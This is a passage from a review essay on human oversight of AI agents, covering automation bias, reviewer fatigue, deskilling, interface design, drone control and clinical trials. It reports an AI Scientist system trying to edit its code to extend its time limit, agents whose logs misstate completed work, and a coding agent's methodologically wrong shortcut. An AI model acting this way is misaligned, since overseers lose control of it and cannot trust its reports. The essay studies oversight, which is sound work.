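The physicians saw the general statement about accuracy and the coloured lights together, so the trial can't separate their effects, but the lights seem more promising. A general statement makes a physician more or less suspicious of every case, which moves the threshold. A red light adds evidence about a particular case, which can raise sensitivity. However, the lights also mean that three other models did some of the reviewing. If those models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT, the light will be green on the errors that the physician most needs to find.

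In an older experiment, which Sánchez appraises, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had invented the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent, so experience protected them only partly. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because working systems make far fewer errors and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

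Reviewers can also miss what a system fails to mark. In a 2026 eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez also covers, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. Their median hit rate on cancers the AI missed was 71 percent when they read alone and 39 percent with the AI's help. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of images that the AI got wrong.

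The cause may be deference to advice in general. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Results from working clinics

Experiments with planted errors are deliberately harsh, and results from clinics look better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readings. By Sánchez's account, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. The share of cancers caught at screening, counting those that came to light between rounds as missed, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5 percent. The readers had therefore become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue,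 rather than just calling more mammograms suspicious. However, the trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, not how often the radiologists corrected the AI.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a language-model chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 2,069 patients and 111 specialists working under heavy time pressure at two hospitals in China. The specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. When patients used the chatbot on their own, consultations were 28.7 percent shorter than those without a report.

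To test whether specialists simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers took 876 sets of clinical notes and trained a program to tell which came from consultations with a PreA report. The program did about as well as guessing. They also found no significant difference between consultations with and without the report in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that the specialists recorded.

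This counts against wholesale copying, but Tao and colleagues had made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. For history, diagnosis and tests, specialists also left the notes blank in about a quarter to a third of cases, so there was nothing to compare with the report. Notes disagreed with the report in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent of all cases. If the chatbot mostly reached the conclusions that the specialists would have reached themselves, the notes would look the same whether or not the specialists had thought independently. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial doesn't show how often specialists catch them, and it doesn't contradict the experiments in which physicians followed wrong advice.

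### Reviewing finished work

In these trials, a physician received advice and then made a decision, but someone who reviews an agent's work often sees the result of many steps the agent has already taken. Most deployed agents depend on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74 percent of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

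In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially.

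A program that calculates drug doses might work for adults but fail for infants. A reviewer who tries it on five adults has checked it, but those tests cannot reveal the problem. Telling the reviewer to pay more attention would achieve little, because they haven't thought of where the program might fail. A better display may not help them think of it either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

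How well professionals catch an agent's errors in everyday work is less clear. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical research on overseeing AI uses controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks. People in such studies may check less carefully than they would on their own projects, or more carefully because they know that checking is the point of the exercise.

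### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who knows what to look for may still do worse after many requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. By the end, they refused dangerous commands hardly more often than ordinary users refused routine ones.

The refusal rate alone doesn't show why tired reviewers refuse fewer harmful requests. If they also refuse fewer harmless ones, their threshold for refusing has probably risen, and sending them fewer pointless requests may lower it again. If they refuse as many harmless requests as before, they have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and probably need a break. To distinguish these cases, a deployer has to record how often reviewers refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

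*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking records for signs of reviewer fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or review times that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A nurse who knows the hospital times her reviews can leave each order open for 30 seconds without reading it. The share of recommendations that clinicians override is also hard to interpret. As Sánchez notes, a rate near zero can come from uncritical acceptance or from an accurate model and easy cases, while a high rate may be due to fatigue.

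### Does using AI wear away skill?

Rest can cure fatigue, but a reviewer who has lost the skill to do the work needs practice to recover it. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a physician inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths at the end of 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre.

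Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The endoscopists may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on how long each inspection took.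 The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls. If those rates had been high partly by luck, this would happen even without any loss of skill.

With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Similar systems usually raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude that trials of such systems may exaggerate the benefit because the endoscopists in them do worse than usual when the AI is off.

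Two later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of patients found to have at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3 percent before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. Among inexperienced ones, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's share after removal differed significantly from its share at the start. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI also did not decline over three years, which an accompanying editorial called *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

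These studies don't rule out a loss. The inexperienced Norwegians gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden one. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may also differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once endoscopists stop using AI altogether. In that case, the Polish endoscopists had got used to searching with AI rather than forgotten how to find adenomas.

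### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that fatigue and skill loss are parts of one process, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so its reviewer falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. The agent also does the work that the reviewer would have learned from. As the reviewer's knowledge fades, the shortcuts become harder to avoid.

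They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they treat a tired reviewer's approval as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent would then be harder to review, and reviewers would miss more of its errors.

The evidence for this process is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline within a single session. For a loss of skill over months, one colonoscopy study found a decline but had serious confounding, and two others found no decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from catching someone else's mistake. They present the feedback loop as a risk that has not been observed. The loop also depends on developers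 using approvals in training without checking whether the approved work was sound.

Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their own work. Reviewers might also learn from seeing an agent's mistakes, as air traffic controllers learn where their tools go wrong. A direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for a year, with one group also doing part of the work by hand, and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

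Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise the agent's actions. This is a good reason to think that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish that people get worse at it.

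Many of the proposed remedies concern schedules. Deployers would enforce breaks, divide long oversight tasks into shifts, and rotate people between doing the same work with and without assistance. They would also drop output targets that reward quick approval, and would not ask anyone to review work if they benefit from its approval. Breaks and rotation are a small burden compared with an injured patient, and the decline within Anthropic's sessions makes them reasonable even if the long-term argument is wrong.

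Regular work without AI is meant to preserve skill, and a hospital could require a minimum number of hands-on hours, as UK air traffic control does. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, because in the second period the endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. If their skill declined, that much practice did not prevent it. Feedback on that work may help more than the number of hours, for example if a colleague reviews the recording and points out what the endoscopist missed.

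Sánchez suggests that hospitals regularly audit how well clinicians perform without AI, but cautions that nobody knows how often or how precisely. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish endoscopists averaged 76 each across the two periods combined. A large department could therefore detect a decline of that size across its whole staff, but could not tell which clinicians had declined.

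Another remedy is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the agent's. This keeps their skills in use and stops the agent's answer from anchoring theirs. But it takes about as long as doing the work without an agent, so most deployers could use it only for their riskiest decisions.

### The case against mandatory review

All of these remedies take staff time, which is wasted if the agent would do better unreviewed. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in a JAMA essay of August 2026 that this will soon be true of some medical care. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030, and that physicians who try to correct its errors are likely to make its results worse.

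In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and AI improved results when people alone had outperformed AI alone. When AI had outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored only slightly higher than those who could not (a median of 76 versus 74 percent), although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why, but Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

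More recent comparisons favour the models by wider margins. Medical Economics describes one in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so 15.9 percent of the time on 302 of the same cases. On another set of 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

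Emanuel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75 percent of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion can coexist with automation bias, in which people accept too much, because a reviewer who can't tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones will make both kinds of mistake. Raising the reviewer's threshold for overriding the agent would spoil fewer good answers but let more errors through, and lowering it would do the reverse, so adjusting the threshold can't make up for poor judgment of which answers are right.

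Leaving out the reviewer has precedents. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an autonomous system screened for eye disease and no specialist checked its results at the point of care. The system found 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Anthropic's automated check was also a far better safeguard against dangerous commands than the human testers.

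Defenders of review can question how much the medical evidence proves. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of it comes from simulated examinations, and that a few recent studies still found that physicians did as well as AI or better. A written case contains facts that somebody has already gathered and judged relevant, but a physician at the bedside may notice something that isn't in the record. Studies that compare AI alone with physicians alone also don't measure the effect of having a physician review the AI's work. Two of Emanuel's co-authors have a financial interest in the essay's conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

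Results may also depend on how people and AI work together. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits from training or a more collaborative workflow. These findings are encouraging for hospitals whose physicians now work without AI, but they don't address Emanuel and colleagues' comparison of physicians using AI with AI alone.

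A stronger reply is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. The pharmacist in the earlier example caught 12 wrong orders and challenged 49 sound ones. If a challenge only delays an order, and we ignore the pharmacist's time, the review is worthwhile when a wrong order does more than about four times the harm of a needless delay. That is easily true when the wrong order is a lethal overdose and the delay is a ten-minute phone call. It might not be true in an emergency, where a delay can also be fatal.

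Deployers also need to know that their agent performs better than the professional. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates patients' risk of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A hospital that had let it act alone because it was widely used would have harmed patients. But the clinicians who saw its alerts every day hadn't exposed the problem either, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Finding it took a study of thousands of patients, which suggests that some of the money hospitals spend on reviewing single actions would do more good if spent on measuring the agent's results.

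Such measurements could compare the agent alone with the agent plus a reviewer on the same cases, which most of the physician trials did not do. If the reviewer lowers accuracy and needless challenges do real harm, requiring a signature on every action is hard to justify as a safety measure. The comparison may well favour keeping the review when the reviewer knows things the agent does not, such as how the patient looked that morning.

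A deployer can also have people review only part of an agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work but 29.6 percent of the other's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have thought the systems equally good and might have hired too few reviewers.

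## What should the interface show, and what should it let the operator do?

People who review an agent's work, whether all of it or only part, depend on what the interface shows them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. A button that pauses a sepsis agent is of little use to a nurse who can't tell which orders the agent has placed or whether it is working from yesterday's blood results.

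Passi and Singh found that developers of the agent systems they observed concentrated on intervention, and sometimes on control, but neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is often easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Operators can steer an agent before it starts (for example, by limiting which files it can open), monitor it while it works, and audit the results and records afterwards. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did all of this and also revised plans with the agent, which Passi and Singh count as steering. Much of their oversight was meant to prevent errors rather than find them.

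Steering an agent takes effort. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers debated how much of the method to spell out for an agent. The agent made its own assumptions when instructions were sparse, but detailed instructions took more work to write and could give away the solution the researchers wanted to test. Operators also need to be able to set limits that the agent can't change. When Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system that automates research, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

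### One fruit fly in place of the group

The same laboratory tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the accepted range, so the file would have passed a check of the output alone.

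The researchers checked the agent's steps and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. Similarly, a hospital agent that calculated every dose for a patient of average weight would pass the same kind of check whenever the actual patient's weight was average.

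An operator therefore needs to see some of the method, but a full record is often too long to read. Passi and Singh take an example from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, to find the two US cities farthest apart from west to east where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour, probably longer than working out the answer by hand.

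*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* presents a tool that makes such logs easier to use. A developer can pause the agents, return to an earlier message, edit it and run the work again from there to see whether changing a doubtful step changes the answer. The tool suits software and simulations, but it can't undo real-world actions such as giving a patient a drug.

Another approach is to show a few signs that reveal a failure quickly. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, the researcher can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

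The plot would not reveal other errors, though. Numbering starts at zero in Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines still alternate and the plot looks plausible. A display built around known failures needs a second kind of check for other errors, such as a comparison with a few frames labelled by hand.

### From a spoken command to a drone in flight

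Showing the operator the right information is harder when the agent moves machines. Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), the Danish drone researchers who consider interfaces and oversight as critical as algorithms, describe one design in *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*. Their system is for two projects. NAMUR covers firefighting and search and rescue, while PERSIST covers the monitoring of sites such as power plants over days and shifts.

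The system has five agents based on language models. A coordinator interprets the operator's command and divides it up, a spatial agent finds places on a map, and a swarm agent prepares the drones' movements. An events agent keeps track of scheduled tasks, and a summariser reports what happened. The agents call deterministic tools for calculations and flight commands. These tools are ordinary programs that always give the same output for the same input. The language model can choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong destination, but it doesn't calculate the geometry itself.

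Suppose that an operator says "Move drone 5 to the main building", one of the paper's sample commands.

| Stage | What the system does | What the operator sees and can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | The coordinator splits the command into finding the building and moving the drone | Can review the sub-tasks |
| Locating | The spatial agent finds the building on a digital map and obtains its coordinates | Can check the destination in the preview |
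| Preparing | The swarm agent drafts a movement request for drone 5 | Previews the request and confirms or refuses it |
| Flying | A tool passes the drone's number and destination to the planning and flight-control software | Watches the drone's position and can give a new command |
| Reporting | The summariser describes the action and stores the description | Can compare the summary with the drone's live position |

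The preview is the operator's last chance to stop the command before the drone moves. If the site has two large buildings, the agent may pick the wrong one, and the deterministic tool will then calculate an accurate route to the wrong place. Drawing the destination on the map would expose the mistake, whereas a preview that only repeated the operator's words would look correct.

An error in the stored summary can also affect later commands. If the operator next says "Now, move it to the nearest safe landing zone", the coordinator uses the summary to work out what "it" refers to. If the summary names the wrong drone, the coordinator could send that drone to the landing zone, so the preview needs to identify both the drone and the destination.

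An operator who approves a scheduled command at noon, such as "Return all drones to base at 18:00", can't know what the wind will be like by evening. If the system requires a second approval at 18:00, someone has to be at the screen. Alternatively, a deployer could let the drones fly unattended only if the weather and battery levels are within preset limits. That rule would then be part of the operating envelope.

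Merritt and colleagues drew on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with power-plant security staff, and their team has shown the prototype controlling ground vehicles and drones. But the paper reports no controlled trial, so it provides no evidence on how many bad commands operators would refuse at the preview, or how approval fatigue would affect them after they had approved a hundred good commands.

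### The physician's cockpit

Google has tested a similar approval step in g-AMIE, a medical system described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The system interviews patients by text chat about their symptoms and medical history but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient.

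A separate guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains advice specific to that patient, the agent revises it, making up to three attempts. Instructing the model not to give advice isn't enough, because a model trained to be helpful may still answer when a worried patient asks whether they might have cancer.

After the interview, another agent drafts a message to the patient and writes a note in a standard medical format: what the patient reported, measured findings, an assessment with possible diagnoses, and a plan. The physician sees both in a "clinician cockpit", which Google designed with ten physicians. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

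The transcript lets the physician check the note against what the patient said. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had little reason to question that rating.

The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. The actors played each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and another group of physicians rated the results.

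After review, an automated grader found g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7 percent of scenarios, compared with 63.3 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 percent for the primary care physicians. The independent physicians also rated the overall quality of g-AMIE's cases higher. They judged that g-AMIE withheld individual advice in 90.0 percent of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7 percent, and the primary care physicians in 71.7 percent. Some of the lapses were debatable, such as suggesting that a patient keep a more detailed record of blood pressure.

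Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. But reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes.

In the study, the reviewers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13, while edits to the human clinicians' diagnoses tended to improve them. This difference could partly be regression towards the mean, since good work has more room to get worse. The reviewers also corrected invented details and improved recommendations for follow-up, which a diagnosis score doesn't measure. However, the independent physicians judged that reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 26 scenarios.

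Vedadi and colleagues expect better results from a more developed system because the reviewers had no special training and few ways to contact the patient. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The human clinicians were also unused to interviewing patients without advising them, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they perform in normal practice. The actors' scenarios had known answers and involved no physical examination. Google's parent company funded the study.

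Reviewing later also means that nobody may be watching when a patient describes an emergency. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians instead monitored conversations live for safety while AMIE talked to real patients at a Boston clinic and gave them possible diagnoses directly. The monitoring required patients to use a laptop or desktop computer instead of a phone, which kept some from using the system. A deployer has to weigh the ability to stop a dangerous conversation against the physician time it takes and the patients who may be unable to use the system.

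### What explanations do

The g-AMIE note includes justifications for its diagnoses, which some reviewers deleted to shorten it. Whether explanations help a reviewer seems to depend on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

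| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

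Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge when to follow the AI. But the AI was also right more often in that format. When they compared only cases where the advice was equally correct in every format, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning. However, this comparison left out cases where the AI's help could have made a larger difference, and another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured the step-by-step format.

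The last column gives another reason for doubt, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The reasoning therefore did not clearly help them catch errors. These figures are uncertain too, because the AI was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and those cases were not always the same across formats.

The list of five did worst, perhaps because a list that looks complete discourages a physician from thinking of anything else. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye, but GPT-4's list started with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma.

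*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished web search. Twelve people used a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the checklist. They took longest with the checklist. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the process had seemed reasonable. The accuracy ranking is tentative, because the study was small and each format came with different tasks.

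A list of the agent's assumptions addresses a common type of error. In an earlier part of the same research, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the children's price and used an estimate that only three participants noticed. A line reading "children's price not found, estimate used" would have shown the others where to look. But such a list is not enough by itself, because the redesigned display that left accuracy unchanged also had one.

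### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

The checklist could also be wrong, because the researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, they ticked it. One participant in the earlier part had been misled by such an error in the log when ordering a pizza with two side dishes. The log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

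Such errors are hard to find by reading the log because the system that acts also describes what it did. If it misreads a web page, it is likely to repeat the misreading in its report. A language model's explanation of its reasoning may also not match the process that produced the action. Passi and Singh therefore think that asking an agent why it acted is a poor substitute for reliable records.

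Suppose that an agent fails at 5 percent of its tasks. It reports success after 98 percent of the tasks it completes, but also after 90 percent of those it fails, because it seldom detects its own failures. The chance that a task reported as successful has in fact failed is then

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 4.6 percent

The report has barely reduced the operator's uncertainty. If the task also passed a separate check that passes 98 percent of completed tasks and only 2 percent of failed ones, the chance that it had failed would drop to about 0.1 percent.

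Evidence of this kind comes from sources other than the agent's account, such as the contents of the cart, the position sent by a drone's own receiver, or the pharmacy's record of an order. A second AI model, even one from another company, doesn't provide it by only reading the agent's log and would have to check a source such as the cart itself.

The agent's account can still save time by showing a reviewer what to check. Passi and Singh recommend that users be able to click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. This works best if the click leads to the original record rather than a longer version of the agent's own account.

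### Answering before or after the AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after they see the AI's analysis. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which could point out where their diagnoses agreed and disagreed with its own. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other recorded its own answers first and could then revise them.

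Physicians scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and the AI alone scored 87 percent. The difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't establish which order was better overall. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

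The trial can't show which order helps physicians catch the AI's mistakes, because nobody planted errors in its advice, so the result is weaker evidence against having physicians answer first than it seems. The AI was more accurate than the physicians on average, so being influenced by it usually helped. With an agent that is usually right, the AI-first order could look better even if it let more of the agent's rare errors through.

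Recording an answer first also lets a hospital measure what the AI changes. Among physicians who did so, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. If they had seen it from the start, no one could have told which cases it improved and which it made worse. Answering first added about a minute per case, though that difference could have been chance. Physicians in both groups had to write full answers, so the extra step would add more time where the alternative is a single click.

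The physicians' answers also sometimes influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received them beforehand, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should send the AI only the case and hide the AI's analysis until the physician has answered.

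### Deliberate friction

Asking for an answer first is one form of deliberate friction, a step that slows people down so that they think before going on. It is needed because people often don't notice that they have stopped checking. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible work from an agent without evaluating it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

Friction can work, but people tend to dislike it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, having people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. The most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, so a developer who chose the version with the best user ratings might discard a more effective one.

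The type of question an interface asks also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another answered "what if" questions about changing a key step, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked "what if" questions, although participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

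Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their evidence is weak. The group asked about assumptions was more accurate than the group asked no questions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed after adjustment for the participants' characteristics and the tasks. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) also cites findings that forced reflection can worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue among physicians.

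Even a question that helps reviewers catch errors may take too much time if the interface asks it every time. Suppose an agent proposes 200 drug orders in a shift, 4 of them wrong, and a 30-second question raises the reviewer's chance of catching each wrong order by 10 percentage points. Asking it for every order takes 100 minutes and catches 0.4 more wrong orders on average, or one for every 250 minutes. If 20 of the orders are for high-risk drugs and include 2 of the wrong ones, asking only about those 20 takes 10 minutes and catches 0.2 more on average, or one for every 50 minutes. The reviewer is also less likely to start answering out of habit.

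Friction is probably most useful when it makes the reviewer check independent evidence. A nurse can tick a box labelled "I have checked this dose" in a second, without checking it. If she instead has to enter the patient's latest kidney result from the laboratory record, she may discover that the agent used an old one.

### Alerts and tunnel vision

An alert, by contrast, directs attention to one item without slowing the rest of the work. Merritt and colleagues warn that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but encourage attention tunnelling, in which an operator concentrates on the flagged item and loses the overview. They cite a 2024 study by Bahodi and colleagues, in which novices supervised several robots. For example, an operator might study a heat signature flagged by drone 3 while drone 7 drifts into smoke without raising an alert. The breast-screening readers who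 missed more of the cancers their AI had not marked may have had a similar problem.

One person supervising several video feeds can rarely do without alerts, but the interface could keep the whole map visible when an alert opens and mark areas that no drone has searched. It could also show how long ago the operator last looked at each drone, although that would require eye tracking or a record of which feeds the operator opened.

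Whether alerts help overall depends on how many of the dangerous events they cover. Suppose they raise the share of flagged events that operators notice from 70 to 95 percent, but lower the share of unflagged events that operators notice from 50 to 30 percent. If the alerts cover 80 of 100 dangerous events, operators will notice 20 more of the flagged events and 4 fewer of the others. If the alerts cover only 40, operators will notice 10 more of the flagged events but 12 fewer of the others, and would do better with the alerts switched off.

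## How can people govern an agent when there are only minutes or seconds to decide?

An alert that leads an operator to the right drone is useless if it comes too late. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and all of this must take less time than the harm:

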